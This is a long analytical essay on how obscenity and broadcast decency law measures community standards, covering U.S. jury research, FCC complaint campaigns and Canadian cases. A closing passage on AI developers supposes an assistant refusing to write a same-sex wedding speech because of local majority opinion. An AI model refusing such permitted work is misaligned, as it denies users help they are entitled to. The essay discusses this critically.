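In March 1990 Linz and colleagues ran a more elaborate experiment for the trial of Ellwest Stereo Theaters, a Memphis company charged over three pornographic films. They called random phone numbers in the five western Tennessee counties from which the jurors would come. Of the 496 adults who completed the phone interview, 123 came to watch a film and were paid $30.

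The researchers assigned the participants to films at random. Seventy-five people watched one of the charged films, which showed explicit but consensual sex. Another 25 watched an hour of clips from "slasher" films, in which women are stabbed, shot and dismembered. Almost any local video shop rented out films like these. The researchers had the remaining 23 watch an ordinary Hollywood film to check whether answering the same questions twice was enough to change people's answers, and found that it wasn't.

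Participants answered questions about a written description of the material, watched their film alone, and then answered questions about the film itself.

| Question | Before watching | After watching |
|---|---|---|
| **Charged sex films** | | |
| Depictions acceptable to me, for adults who want them | 77% | 73% |
| Depictions tolerated in my community | 77% | 71% |
| **Violent clips** | | |
| Depictions acceptable to me, for adults who want them | 75% | 50% |
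| Depictions tolerated in my community | 83% | 83% |

Participants who had seen the charged films then imagined the same film with bondage and simulated rape, and later with actors under 18. On an eight-point scale where higher scores meant less acceptable, the average rating rose from 3.6 for the real film to about 5.4 with bondage and simulated rape and 7.0 with actors under 18.

The law matched the participants' views about children, but it let prosecutors charge films of consensual sex, which about three-quarters of viewers accepted. Prosecutors could not charge the slasher films as obscene, however gory, because obscenity requires sexual content. Linz and colleagues conclude that the law was "wrong" about what people in western Tennessee disapproved of, and that prosecutors who took community standards seriously would have pursued sexual violence instead.

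The evidence about the sex films is better than that about the violent ones. Only 25 people saw the violent clips, and 58% of them still thought adults should be able to obtain such a video, which hardly shows that the community condemned it.

Acceptance of the sex films may also have been lower than the table suggests. The defendant paid for the research, and one of the defendant's lawyers, Bradley Shafer, is a co-author. People who agree to watch a film that may be pornographic are also unlikely to be typical. In a separate telephone survey of 478 residents, only 52% found such depictions acceptable for adults, and 40% called themselves very religious, compared with 25% of the film viewers.

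The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how people who refused to watch any film would have answered. They still found a majority for acceptance unless they assumed that refusers differed very sharply from viewers. The telephone figure probably reflects the district's views better, and it suggests a narrow majority.

Participants seem to have judged their neighbours fairly accurately on sex but not on violence. Half of those who saw the violent clips accepted what they showed, but 83% thought the community tolerated it. The telephone survey had a similar gap, with 53% accepting violent films and 74% believing that others tolerated them. Linz and colleagues had expected this, because residents saw the films on open display and knew of no prosecutions. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since the questions used "acceptable" for the respondent's own view and "tolerated"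 for the community's, and people can tolerate things they don't accept. But the same wording produced almost no gap for the sex films, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap for violence.

The Memphis findings on sex films are a problem for the researchers' account of Charlotte, however. Memphis had an obscenity prosecution too, but its residents did not noticeably underestimate their neighbours' tolerance of the films. Perhaps the case attracted less publicity, or arrests affect perceptions less than the researchers thought.

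### Why judges kept surveys from juries

Linz and colleagues showed people the actual films because of a ruling against Dennis and Barbara Pryba, who owned bookshops and video shops in Virginia. In 1987 a federal jury convicted them of racketeering over obscene material worth $105.30, and the government seized three bookshops and nine video shops. *Emasculating the Defense in Obscenity Cases* (Sordillo, 1990) describes the evidence the jury never heard.

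John McConahay, a psychologist at Duke University, had directed a poll for the defence. His interviewers asked whether adults should be able to get material showing "nudity and sex" if they wanted it, and explained that this included close-ups of intercourse, bondage and group sex. The judge, T. S. Ellis III, excluded the poll. He thought a verbal description could not convey the impact of the pictures, some of which showed women being hurt. He also ruled that the poll had measured what respondents themselves accepted, when the legal question was what the community accepted.

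The Memphis results give the first objection some support. Seeing the sex films barely changed people's answers, but a third of those who had accepted violence on paper no longer did after watching it. Still, pollsters can't easily satisfy the objection. The Prybas' lawyers pointed out that a researcher who showed people the films might be committing a crime, and the Memphis prosecutor had not promised Linz and colleagues that they wouldn't be arrested for showing obscene material.

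The second objection is more puzzling, because if residents' own opinions are irrelevant, the community's acceptance can only mean what residents believe about one another. Those beliefs may be wrong. American courts have never settled whether a community standard is the sum of residents' own views or the norm they perceive. Linz and colleagues asked the Memphis judge which to measure and did not get a clear answer.

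Ellis also rejected a study by the sociologist Joseph Scott, who had visited local shops to see what they sold and talked to their clerks. The judge called it a "one-man, eight-day unscientific poll of purveyors and purchasers of smut". The wording was rude, but people who work in adult bookshops are a poor sample of the public. Yet a North Carolina appeals court had recently ordered a new trial because the trial judge had excluded the same kind of evidence from Scott. An Illinois court had also ruled in 1980 that a judge was wrong to exclude an opinion poll, because without it the jurors had no way of knowing the local standard. Sordillo thinks these rulings were exceptions and that most courts excluded a survey whenever they were in doubt.

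Six of the Prybas' jurors later told a journalist how they had judged community standards without the poll. They considered themselves more conservative than the average resident, so they tried to see the material as their parents, relatives and neighbours would. This was a conscientious attempt to follow the instruction, but they were guessing at the views of people who were not a random sample of northern Virginia. Some of the jurors later felt that the outcome had been unfair to the Prybas, and they blamed the vagueness of the *Miller* test. Summers and Miller (2009), in *How Social Sciences Can Right Thirty-Five Years Worth of Obscenity Wrongs*, note that under such a law defendants may not know whether they are guilty until the jury returns its verdict.

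Jurors may disregard a survey even when the court admits it. Researchers in Hawaii presented statewide surveys in more than a dozen obscenity cases. About two-thirds of residents thought that films showing sex acts should be available to adults, but three juries still convicted, and appeals courts reversed the convictions.

A survey can't settle the matter alone, because someone still has to decide how many objections make a standard. This was one of the gaps that the statistician Charles Proctor noticed when he reviewed the Charlotte research. Proctor (1990), in *Research Design to Estimate Offensiveness of Pornographic Material in a Community*, argued that the researchers had described local opinion without measuring a standard. He proposed the following procedure:

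1. A panel of residents ranks about 50 examples of sexual material, and the researchers keep ten that are evenly spaced, from mild to extreme.
2. Small groups of residents place the material on trial on this ten-point scale.
3. A larger sample of residents goes through the ten examples, and each person says where the material stops being acceptable for sale.
4. The researchers combine these individual limits into one community limit and check whether the material on trial goes beyond it.

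For the last step, Proctor suggested the 75th percentile, the level of offensiveness that only a quarter of the community can accept. He also allowed the median or the 90th percentile, as long as both sides agreed on the figure before anyone collected data.

The choice of percentile matters a great deal. Half the Memphis viewers accepted the violent clips, so the clips would be well within the limit at the 75th percentile but right on it at the median. A survey can't determine which percentile is correct. Jurors make the same choice without stating it, and they may not all make it the same way.

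There may also be no common standard to find. In a 1986 case from Hawaii, a trial judge told jurors that they "must" determine the state's standard, and an appeals court objected that such a standard might not exist. Three years later a federal judge in Los Angeles, David Kenyon, dismissed obscenity charges because he could not tell what such a diverse city believed. He said the films would incense the great majority of people there. Most obscenity juries have had little more than impressions like this to go on, but Kenyon did not think his own was good enough evidence to convict anyone.

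### Search records in Pensacola

In 2008 Lawrence Walters, one of the lawyers Steiner quotes on inconsistent juries, was defending a client who ran a pornographic website in Pensacola, Florida. He planned to show the jury Google data in which local searches for "orgy" were more common than searches for "apple pie" or "watermelon".

People answering a pollster may want to seem respectable, and they have less reason to pretend when they search online at home. But search data measures common practice, which is not the same as approval. Some people search for things they would be ashamed to defend, and a few enthusiasts can account for many searches. Searches for watermelons are also not a clear baseline for judging a town's decency. The comparison could make jurors doubt their assumptions about Pensacola, but it could not show them what most residents thought should be legal.

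### Pluralistic ignorance among neighbours

The Court trusts jurors because it assumes people know the area they come from. The Saudi research by Bursztyn and colleagues is evidence against this, because most young husbands underestimated support for women working. The men in the Riyadh experiment did so even though they attended sessions with others from their own area, many of whom they knew, and were offered a reward for guessing the others' views accurately.

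Such a mistake can sustain itself. A husband notices that few of his neighbours' wives have jobs and takes this as a sign that the neighbours disapprove of women working. He says nothing in favour of it and his own wife stays at home, so to the neighbours his household appears to disapprove too. This can happen without anyone lying, and living there longer doesn't correct the mistake, because it only supplies more of the same misleading evidence.

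Accurate information about their neighbours' views made men more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, and it seems to have affected what the women did. About four months later, roughly 16% of the wives of men who had received this information had applied for a job outside the home, compared with about 6% of the other wives.

Saudi Arabia might have been a special case, since its laws on women were changing quickly at the time. Bursztyn and Yanagizawa-Drott therefore joined other economists in a study of 60 countries with about 80% of the world's population. They asked nationally representative samples whether women should be free to work outside the home and whether employers should give women priority for leadership jobs. They also asked respondents how they thought others would answer. People underestimated support for women's freedom to work in almost every country.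 They underestimated support for giving women priority in less gender-equal countries but overestimated it in more gender-equal ones.

The economists attribute the errors partly to stereotypes about what men and women think, and partly to a tendency to give too much weight to the minority's view. If 90% of people support something, people tend to guess a lower figure. By the same logic, if only 10% support it, they may guess a higher figure and think the community is more tolerant than it is.

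### Inferring a standard from what people say about others

Averaging many residents' guesses about what their community finds offensive removes some individual quirks, but not a mistake that most of the residents share. The direction of the mistake is also hard to predict. People in Charlotte underestimated how tolerant their neighbours were, while people in Memphis may have overestimated how tolerant theirs were, at least of violence. A correction that worked for one topic or town could make the estimate worse for another.

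The same problem arises when an AI developer asks local raters whether an answer would offend people in their country, or asks a model to estimate local opinion. It is safer to ask people privately, about specific examples, what they themselves find acceptable, and to ask separately what they think others find acceptable. The second answer is still useful, because a Saudi woman considering applying for a job may want to know what reaction her husband expects from the neighbours, even if he is wrong about them. But an assistant should present it to her as an expectation, and tell her if surveys contradict it.

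Better measurement protects a minority only where the majority is more tolerant than people suppose. This was true of the Saudi husbands, and apparently of many Americans who lived near an adult bookshop. Nigeria shows no sign of a hidden tolerant majority, since only 2% of people there told Pew Research Center that they support same-sex marriage. Some respondents may have hidden their real opinion, but an extraordinary number would have had to do so to conceal a majority in favour. If a developer replaced Nigerians' guesses about one another with an accurate poll of their private views, the assistant would still refuse to write the wedding speech.

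## Broadcast decency rules in the United States

At the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, staff and commissioners rather than a jury decide what the community finds offensive. They apply one community standard to the whole country, so nobody can look for a strict district as obscenity prosecutors do. But they have heard about the community's views mostly from people who complain.

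### The average viewer or listener

A law dating from 1927 forbids "obscene, indecent, or profane language" on the air. Adults have a constitutional right to indecent material, so the courts let the FCC restrict it only between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. According to the FCC's *Industry Guidance On the Commission's Case Law Interpreting 18 U.S.C. § 1464* (2001), a broadcast is indecent if it describes or shows sexual or excretory organs or activities and is "patently offensive as measured by contemporary community standards for the broadcast medium". The FCC considers how explicit the material is, whether it dwells on the subject, and whether it seems meant to titillate or shock.

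A broadcast can be found indecent under this test much more easily than a book can be found obscene under the *Miller* test. The broadcast does not have to appeal to prurient interest, and serious value does not guarantee protection, because officials weigh value as only one part of the context.

The Supreme Court approved this kind of regulation in a case that began with one listener's letter. At about two in the afternoon on 30 October 1973, the New York station WBAI played "Filthy Words", a 12-minute routine in which the comedian George Carlin lists words that nobody may say on the air and repeats them in many different ways. John Douglas, who had heard it in the car with his son, wrote to the FCC a few weeks later. The station's owner, the Pacifica Foundation, knew of no other complaint. Douglas was active in Morality in Media, a campaign group that later filed a brief on the FCC's side.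 In *A Long Island dad heard Carlin's "seven words" on his car radio*, Jaffe (2026) traces the rule that still determines when radio stations can air swearing back to Douglas's letter.

In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FCC's ruling against the station by five votes to four. Justice Stevens, who had attacked jurors' guesswork in *Smith* a year earlier, wrote the main opinion. He reasoned that broadcasts enter people's homes and reach children too young to read. He also stressed that the decision depended on context, comparing the monologue to a pig in the parlour instead of the barnyard.

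Pacifica did not dispute that the broadcast was patently offensive, so the justices did not have to ask how the FCC knew what the community thought. Justice Lewis Powell asserted that the words were vulgar and offensive "to most people". He was probably right, but the case did not require the FCC to check what most people thought.

Justice William Brennan, dissenting, objected that the ruling let "majoritarian tastes" keep a message from the homes of a "receptive, unoffended minority". People who wanted to hear Carlin on the radio that afternoon could not, even though anyone who disliked him could turn the dial. Brennan accused his colleagues of "acute ethnocentric myopia", because words that shocked them were ordinary speech in many American subcultures.

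The 2001 guidance says that the judgment of offensiveness is "not a local one." Officials must ask how an average viewer or listener would react, regardless of how sensitive the person who complained is. The FCC derived this standard from *Hamling*, but left out that decision's reliance on jurors who lived among the people whose views they were estimating.

Crigler (2023) explains in *An Introduction to Indecency*, a broadcasting lawyer's guide for radio stations, that a Los Angeles station cannot argue that its city is more tolerant than Bell Buckle, Tennessee. A station with an adult audience also cannot argue that children don't listen to it. It would have to show that no children were listening to any station in the area. A gay programme on a small community station therefore has to meet the standards of an average person who would never tune in.

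According to a guide published by the Prometheus Radio Project, which supports community radio, the FCC's staff, and ultimately the commissioners, decide what the average person finds offensive. In a 2004 decision, the FCC said that it relied on its "collective experience and knowledge", gained from dealing with lawmakers, courts, broadcasters, interest groups and ordinary citizens. It did not survey anyone. Most of those contacts have a professional interest in the outcome, and the citizens who write in are usually dissatisfied.

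### Who complains

The FCC relies on complaints from the public and does not monitor broadcasts for indecency itself. A complaint has to include the date, the station and a recording, transcript or substantial excerpt. Staff dismiss complaints about late-night programmes or material that falls outside the definition of indecency. If they don't dismiss a complaint, they may ask the station in writing for an explanation and then propose a fine, which the station can contest.

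In a 2001 statement attached to the guidance, Commissioner Susan Ness wrote that a "flood of letters and e-mails" showed the public's outrage. The FCC recorded fewer than 350 indecency complaints that year, according to a news report quoted by the political blog Crooks and Liars (2004). The number rose to about 14,000 in 2002 and 240,000 in 2003.

Most of the increase came from one organisation. ArtsJournal's *99 Percent Of FCC Complaints Made By One Group* reports on an FCC estimate obtained by the trade magazine Mediaweek. According to the estimate, the Parents Television Council, a conservative campaign group, filed 99.8% of the 2003 complaints. The blog also gives 99.9%, which appears to cover part of 2004. If the estimate for 2003 is right, everyone else in the United States sent about 480 complaints that year, not many more than the total for 2001.

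An unpublished estimate in a trade magazine is weak evidence, but later figures are consistent with it. Next TV's *PTC Drives Spike In Smut Gripes* reported that the FCC received 23,547 complaints in July 2005 and that the council said it had filed 23,542. In September, the FCC received only 922. According to Next TV's *Broadcast Complaints Down, FCC Says*, the FCC received 157,016 complaints in the first quarter of that year, more than 138,000 of them in January, when the council was campaigning against one episode of the crime drama *Without a Trace*.

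TVWeek's *PTC E-Mails Generate Results* (2004) reports that the Parents Television Council had 24 employees, who monitored much of prime-time television. When its executives objected to a programme, they emailed an alert to almost a million members, who could use it to complain. In the month the article appeared, the FCC had proposed a record fine of $1.183 million against Fox and its affiliates over *Married by America*, a reality show. The journalist Jeff Jarvis requested the complaints under freedom of information law. He reported that the FCC had produced 90 letters from 23 people, only three of whom had written their own text.

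Michael Powell, the FCC's chairman, argued that organised complaints could still have merit. They can, since a campaign can draw attention to a real breach, and 23 people can be right about a programme that nobody else reported. But while a complaint can be a reason to examine a broadcast, it doesn't show what the average viewer thinks of it. Viewers who enjoyed the programme or didn't mind it have no equivalent form to fill in. Even if every complaint in 2003 had come from a different person, the complainants would have been less than a tenth of one percent of the population.

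The council did not always win. In January 2005 the FCC rejected 36 of its complaints, including some against *Friends* and *Will & Grace*, a comedy with a gay lead character, as Next TV's *FCC Denies Three-Dozen Smut Complaints* reports. But in an earlier case, the council's persistence helped change the rules. When the singer Bono swore during the 2003 Golden Globe Awards, 217 of the 234 complaints came from people associated with the council. The FCC's staff found nothing indecent, because he had used the word once and not in a sexual sense. The council appealed, and in March 2004 the full FCC reversed its staff, so a single swear word could now break the law.

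Complainants can gain control of a decency standard without persuading officials to accept their view of the average viewer. Their complaints determine which programmes officials examine, so the published decisions, from which broadcasters learn the rules, concern material that one group dislikes. AI developers face a similar risk when they treat the users who report answers as representative of a whole community.

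### Gay radio, feminist rap and the blues

Several FCC decisions raise the question of whether its average listener had the majority's prejudices. In August 1986 KPFK, Pacifica's Los Angeles station, broadcast excerpts from *Jerker*, Robert Chesley's play about two gay men who know each other only through erotic phone calls, which end when one of them apparently dies of AIDS. The excerpts aired after 10 p.m. on a programme for gay listeners. A minister who came across them on his car radio complained.

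For nearly a decade after *Pacifica*, the FCC had treated only repeated use of Carlin's words as indecent. In April 1987 it announced that it would apply its general definition instead, and found KPFK in breach. On the same day it ruled against a student station in Santa Barbara for a sexually explicit song and a Philadelphia station for Howard Stern's talk show. Stern's jokes were mostly about heterosexual sex, so the new policy was not aimed only at gay speech. But the FCC also asked the Justice Department to consider prosecuting KPFK, but not Stern's station, for obscenity, and the department declined.

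In 1988 a federal appeals court set aside the ruling against KPFK because the FCC had not justified restricting broadcasts so late in the evening. In 1995 the same court settled on the present limit of 10 p.m., so a station could now air *Jerker* at that hour without breaking the indecency rule. No court decided whether the FCC had misjudged how the average listener would react to the play.

The 2001 guidance includes another gay-themed case. KNON, a community station in Dallas, had played a punk song called "I Want to Be a Homosexual" in the middle of the afternoon. The station argued that the song was political speech that turned anti-gay insults against the people who used them. The FCC's staff fined the station, saying it could have played the song at another hour. The lyrics were graphic enough that a heterosexual version would probably have been fined too. The same document lists daytime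 talk shows by Oprah Winfrey and Geraldo Rivera that discussed orgasms and sexual technique. Both were cleared because of how they presented the subject, so a calm tone helped a broadcaster much more than a political purpose did.

Sarah Jones's "Your Revolution" is a feminist attack on sexual boasting in rap. Jones, a Black poet and performer, borrows phrases from well-known songs and tells the men who sing them that their revolution will not happen between her thighs. KBOO, a community station in Portland, Oregon, played it on an evening programme in October 1999. In May 2001, after a complaint, the FCC's staff proposed a $7,000 fine. They acknowledged the social commentary but thought the sexual references were patently offensive and seemed designed to shock.

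Jones sued. In February 2003 the staff withdrew the fine, calling it a very close case. They had decided the descriptions were not graphic enough to justify it, and noted that schools had asked Jones to perform the song at assemblies. These invitations were some evidence of what a community accepted, and the staff might have looked for such evidence before proposing the fine. Other stations had good reason not to play the song during the 21 months between the proposed fine and its withdrawal.

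In June 2001 the FCC's staff proposed the same fine for a Colorado station that had played an edited version of "The Real Slim Shady" by Eminem, a white rapper. They withdrew it the following January. This makes racial bias harder to infer from Jones's case, although she waited much longer for a reversal. Her case shows disregard more clearly than hostility. Officials applying the test look for sexual references, so they can easily treat a parody of degrading lyrics like the lyrics themselves.

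The FCC's different treatment of a war film and a music documentary is harder to explain. On Veterans Day 2004 ABC broadcast *Saving Private Ryan*, Steven Spielberg's film about the invasion of Normandy, in which soldiers swear constantly. The FCC found it acceptable, reasoning that removing the swearing would have reduced the film's power and realism. In 2006 it proposed a $15,000 fine against KCSM, a public television station in California, for an episode of *The Blues*, Martin Scorsese's documentary series. A blues performer, a record producer and others had used some of the same words in interviews. The FCC thought the programme could have made its points without those words.

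Commissioner Jonathan Adelstein disagreed with the FCC about *The Blues*, arguing that coarse language was part of the culture the documentary portrayed. The FCC had accepted the same argument for soldiers. To treat blues musicians differently, officials had to judge whose way of speaking matters, and they attributed that judgment to the average viewer.

Most of the broadcasters the FCC punished were not minorities or dissidents. Of the 23 examples of indecent material in the 2001 guidance, five come from one talk-show host, Bubba the Love Sponge, and many others are crude jokes about heterosexual sex. The evidence of prejudice comes from how officials weighed context in a handful of cases.

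### Vague standards in court

After the Golden Globes decision, the FCC also ruled against Fox because the singer Cher and the television personality Nicole Richie had sworn during live awards shows in 2002 and 2003. Fox and other broadcasters challenged the FCC's policy. In July 2010 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, struck it down in *Fox Television Stations, Inc. v. FCC*.

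When a rule is vague, speakers who can't tell what it forbids will avoid lawful speech, and officials can enforce it according to their own preferences, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2010) explains in its summary of the decision. The judges found both problems in the FCC's policy. Some CBS stations had declined to show a documentary about the attacks of 11 September 2001 because firefighters swore in it. The FCC had also found "bullshit" patently offensive in the police drama *NYPD Blue* but not "dickhead", without convincingly explaining the difference.

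The judges used the FCC's own decisions to illustrate the risk of discrimination. They asked how swearing could be more essential to the realism of a fictional film than to interviews with real people about their lives. It was "hard not to speculate", they wrote, that the FCC was more comfortable with a mainstream film than with a documentary about an "outsider genre of musical experience". They argued that even if these outcomes had an innocent explanation, nothing in the policy would prevent discrimination in future. They did not find that the commissioners were prejudiced. Rusch, in *Second Circuit Invalidates FCC Indecency Policy*, quotes the court's conclusion that "even the risk" of such subjective decisions raised grave concerns.

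The judges could make this argument because the FCC publishes its reasons. If a jury had cleared the film and found the documentary indecent, the judges would have had no stated reasons to compare.

In June 2012, the Supreme Court ruled for the broadcasters in *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.*, but for a narrower reason. Justice Anthony Kennedy noted that the disputed broadcasts aired before the FCC changed its policy in 2004. The networks therefore had no fair notice that a single swear word on Fox or seven seconds of nudity in ABC's *NYPD Blue* could break the rules. The justices did not decide whether the policy violated the First Amendment or whether to overrule *Pacifica*. They also set aside the appeals court's judgment, so that court's warning about discriminatory enforcement does not bind the FCC.

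### The regulator's defence

The FCC's best argument is that broadcasters, unlike booksellers, can't turn children away without also refusing adults, as Justice Powell pointed out in *Pacifica*. A warning doesn't help someone who tunes in halfway through. The rule also moves indecent material to the night instead of banning it, so a minority audience still has some access to it.

This argument has weakened as audiences have moved away from broadcasting. The FCC does not police indecency on cable or satellite television, and a child with a phone can find material much more indecent than Carlin's monologue. Commissioner Harold Furchtgott-Roth noted in 2001 that a programme streamed online would probably have more constitutional protection than the same programme on the air. Even where the argument holds, it supports keeping explicit sex off the air when children are listening, but doesn't explain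 why officials should decide whether a blues musician needs to swear.

The FCC also defends judging each case in context. After the 2010 decision, it complained that the appeals court had rejected the agency's whole approach in a case about only isolated swear words, even though *Pacifica* had endorsed attention to context and earlier courts had rejected claims of vagueness. Tristani (2001) had gone further in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Gloria Tristani*, calling the vagueness of the standard a myth and lax enforcement the real problem.

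Judging broadcasts in context protects valuable work. On this basis, the FCC cleared the nudity in *Schindler's List*, a lesson on birth control filmed in a Seattle school, and a news report in which a gangster swore ten times in seven sentences. A fixed list of forbidden words would have ruled out both *Saving Private Ryan* and *The Blues*. But officials make allowances for context more readily when they recognise a work as serious. They could reduce the risk of prejudice by comparing each new case with an earlier one about a more familiar group, and explaining any difference before they announce a fine.

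### Complaints and enforcement up to 2026

Indecency fines became rare after 2012. The FCC dismissed more than a million old complaints and said it would focus on the worst cases. In 2015 it proposed a fine of $325,000, then the maximum for one incident, against a Virginia station that had briefly shown a pornographic image during a news report.

The rule remains in force, and people still use it to object to things it does not cover. In February 2026 the Puerto Rican singer Bad Bunny performed at the Super Bowl, mostly in Spanish. A Republican congressman, Randy Fine, called for an investigation, and the FCC asked NBC for transcripts. Commissioner Anna Gomez read them and found no violation, according to Aaj News' *FCC finds no indecency in Bad Bunny Super Bowl performance* (2026). More than 128 million people watched the show, and counts of the complaints range from hundreds to about 2,000.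 Some called the show too sexual, but others objected to the Spanish lyrics and Latin American imagery, as NDTV's *Bad Bunny Super Bowl Halftime Show Hit With 2,000 FCC Complaints* reports. Anyone who inferred the national standard from these complaints would have included hostility to Spanish in it.

Organised complainants have also moved beyond indecency. *Bozell Seeks FCC Refusal To Renew ABC Station Licenses* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that the Media Research Center asked the FCC in June 2026 not to renew the licences of ABC's eight stations. The Center is a conservative group whose founder also founded the Parents Television Council. The dispute concerns alleged political bias, and ABC sued the FCC in August over the challenges to its licences.

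A separate proceeding concerns the age ratings that the television industry gives its own programmes. In an April notice, the FCC (2026) said that parents had raised concerns about "controversial gender identity issues" in children's programmes, but it cited no survey of parents. It asked whether such programmes should carry different ratings or descriptions, and whether more faith-based organisations should sit on the board that oversees the ratings.

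Supporters argue that a label forbids nothing and lets parents decide. *Carr Slams House Democrats Opposed to Alerting Parents to LGBTQ Content* (Hearn, 2026) reports that Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, accused Democrats who opposed the idea of wanting to keep parents "in the dark". Forty-seven House Republicans wrote in support of the review. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts replied in a letter to the FCC that there is "nothing indecent about being transgender" (Markey, 2026).

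Both sides have claimed public support on weak evidence. DNA's *Trump's FCC Wants Warning Labels on LGBTQ+ TV Shows* (2026) reports that 80% of public comments opposed the labels, but people who send comments to a regulator, like people who send complaints, are not a random sample. A letter from 68 members of Congress, published by the Congressional Equality Caucus (2026), cites a survey in which 78% of non-LGBTQI+ Americans said that everyone deserves to feel represented in the media, although someone could believe that and still want a label.

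A better poll would show how many parents want the proposed label, but majority support would not make it fair. The existing labels cover content such as violence, coarse language and sexual situations, whoever the characters are. The proposed label would single out a programme because a character is transgender, even if everything she does would be rated suitable for all ages if another character did it.

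## Canada's tolerance test and the European Court's margin of appreciation

American courts and regulators have argued about how large the community should be and who should speak for it, but their tests still depend partly on what offends it. Canada's Supreme Court spent twenty years trying to make a community standard fair to minorities, then in 2005 stopped using one to decide what is indecent. The European Court of Human Rights, which now covers 46 countries, still defers to national authorities on moral questions, but much less on some subjects than on others.

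### What Canadians would let each other see

Since 1959 Canada's Criminal Code has defined obscenity as the "undue exploitation of sex". *Reconstitutions of Harm* (Jochelson and Gacek, 2019) describes how judges interpreted "undue". In 1962, in a case about *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the Supreme Court abandoned the *Hicklin* rule and turned to community standards. The community was all of Canada, and judges usually had to identify its standard themselves because few obscenity cases went before a jury.

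In *Towne Cinema Theatres v. The Queen* (1985), Chief Justice Brian Dickson explained that the standard was tolerance, not taste. Moon (2025) summarises the test as what Canadians would tolerate other Canadians seeing, rather than what they would tolerate seeing themselves. Suppose a man in Calgary would walk out of a gay film but doesn't mind if his neighbour stays to the end. A Canadian judge was supposed to count only the man's willingness to let his neighbour watch, whereas an American juror could count the man's disgust against the film.

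The tolerance test helps a minority if most people are willing to leave others alone. If most Canadians had wanted to stop their neighbours from reading gay magazines, the test would have enforced that wish. Judges also didn't need evidence of what Canadians would tolerate. According to Moon, they could rely on their own knowledge of public attitudes, so a judge might guess at the norm much as an American juror does.

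Dickson also saw that a community may accept publications that harm some of its members, so he thought material that degraded people could be "undue" even if the public tolerated it. This was the beginning of a harm test, but the courts had not explained how it fitted with the community standard.

### Butler and the turn to harm

In 1987, Donald Butler opened a shop in Winnipeg that sold and rented pornographic videos. Police raided it twice, and he faced 250 charges. He argued that the obscenity law violated the freedom of expression guaranteed by the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of the country's constitution since 1982.

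In *R. v. Butler* (1992) the Supreme Court upheld the law but changed its justification. York University's *Obscenity and Pornography* (2001) reprints much of the judgment. Justice John Sopinka wrote that Parliament could no longer enforce a standard of sexual morality "solely because it reflects the conventions of a given community". It could, however, prevent harm, especially the harm that some pornography might do to women by encouraging men to mistreat them. He sorted pornography as follows:

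- **Explicit sex with violence** is almost always obscene.
- **Explicit sex that is degrading or dehumanizing**, but not violent, is obscene if it creates a substantial risk of harm.
- **Other explicit sex** is generally legal, unless children took part in making the material.

A work with a serious artistic purpose could still escape conviction, and judges had to resolve any doubt in its favour.

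Sopinka kept the community in the test as the "arbiter" of what was undue, because people disagree about what counts as degrading and he didn't want to leave the decision to the tastes of individual judges. Courts therefore had to estimate how much harm Canadians would tolerate. Sopinka admitted that social scientists disagreed about whether pornography caused harm, but he thought Parliament needed only a reasonable basis for believing that it did.

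Crerar (2018) objects that judges still relied on intuition about an abstract community, which made their decisions inconsistent. The word "degrading" left the most room for prejudice. A judge who thought gay sex was degrading in itself could now call it harmful instead of immoral.

### A lesbian magazine and a gay bookshop's imports

Glad Day Bookshop in Toronto sold books and magazines to gay and lesbian readers. According to Freedom to Read's *Fifty Years of Defending Queer Expression*, police seized a copy of the lesbian magazine *Bad Attitude* and on 30 April 1992, about two months after *Butler*, charged the shop, its owner John Scythes and its manager Thomas Ivison with possessing and selling obscene material. On 16 February 1993 Judge C. H. Paris found them all guilty and fined the shop $200.

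The prosecution concerned a sadomasochistic story with pictures, in which a woman ties up a stranger who comes to enjoy it. Judge Paris reasoned that almost everyone would see the potential for harm if the aggressor were a man, and that her being a woman made no difference. Justice Harlan had also swapped the sexes in *Manual Enterprises*, but he compared the photographs of men with pictures of women that American society already tolerated, whereas Paris compared the story with an imaginary one that he assumed Canadians would condemn. Paris also did not consider who wrote the magazine and who read it, although a lesbian reader may not learn the same thing about women from such a story as a man would.

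A customs case suggests more clearly that judges treated gay material differently. Xtra's *Great moments in queer censorship* reports that in July 1992 another judge applied *Butler* to five shipments to Glad Day that customs officers had seized. According to Xtra's *Debating obscenity*, he decided that ordinary sex between gay men who were strangers was dehumanizing and therefore obscene.

The next year the Ontario Court of Appeal considered heterosexual videos that showed consenting adults having sex, with little plot and no violence. Benedet (2015), in *The Paper Tigress*, recounts that prosecutors called these videos dehumanizing too, because they reduced sex to a physical act. The judges required proof that such material caused harm, and they acquitted the sellers. The comparison is imperfect because one case was an importer's appeal and the other a set of criminal trials. The appeal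 judges may also have applied *Butler* more carefully. But the first judge would have had difficulty condemning the gay material if he had also required proof of harm.

The feminist Women's Legal Education and Action Fund (LEAF) had urged the Supreme Court to recognise pornography as harmful to women's equality. Its staff lawyer Kim Buchanan later told Xtra that LEAF had neither expected nor intended the law to target lesbians and gay men. Human Rights Watch complained in *Canada's Anti-Pornography Ruling* that officials had used *Butler* to prosecute a lesbian magazine and destroy books meant for gay readers.

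But criminal prosecutions of this kind did not become common. Benedet searched court decisions and news reports from 1992 to 2012 and found no other criminal obscenity charges over material marketed to gay or lesbian readers. Most of the censorship happened at the border, where officials could keep a book out of the country without charging anyone.

### What customs officers did to Little Sisters

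Little Sisters, a Vancouver bookshop, sold mainly books and magazines written by and for gay men and lesbians, according to the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association's *Appellant's Factum* (1999), the shop's own statement of its case. It imported most of its gay and lesbian erotica from the United States. The association joined the shop in suing the government over repeated seizures. By the time the trial opened in October 1994, the shop and its supporters had spent about $250,000 on legal fees.

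The Supreme Court of Canada decided *Little Sisters Book & Art Emporium v. Canada* in 2000. All nine judges accepted that customs officers had treated the shop unfairly. Justice Ian Binnie, writing for six of them, compared the shop with other importers. General bookshops carried some of the same titles but were not treated the same way. The Vancouver Public Library routinely stocked books that Little Sisters sold and little or nothing that heterosexual sex shops sold, yet the government could not point to any of those shops under similar blanket surveillance. There was also no evidence that gay erotica was more likely than heterosexual erotica to be obscene.

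Binnie concluded that officers had targeted the shop because they considered it "different", and had been high-handed and dismissive of its right to import lawful books. He found they had violated its rights to equality and free expression. The comparison between shops was strong evidence whatever anyone thought of the books, because a book's content can't explain why officers would stop it on its way to a gay bookshop but let it through to a general one.

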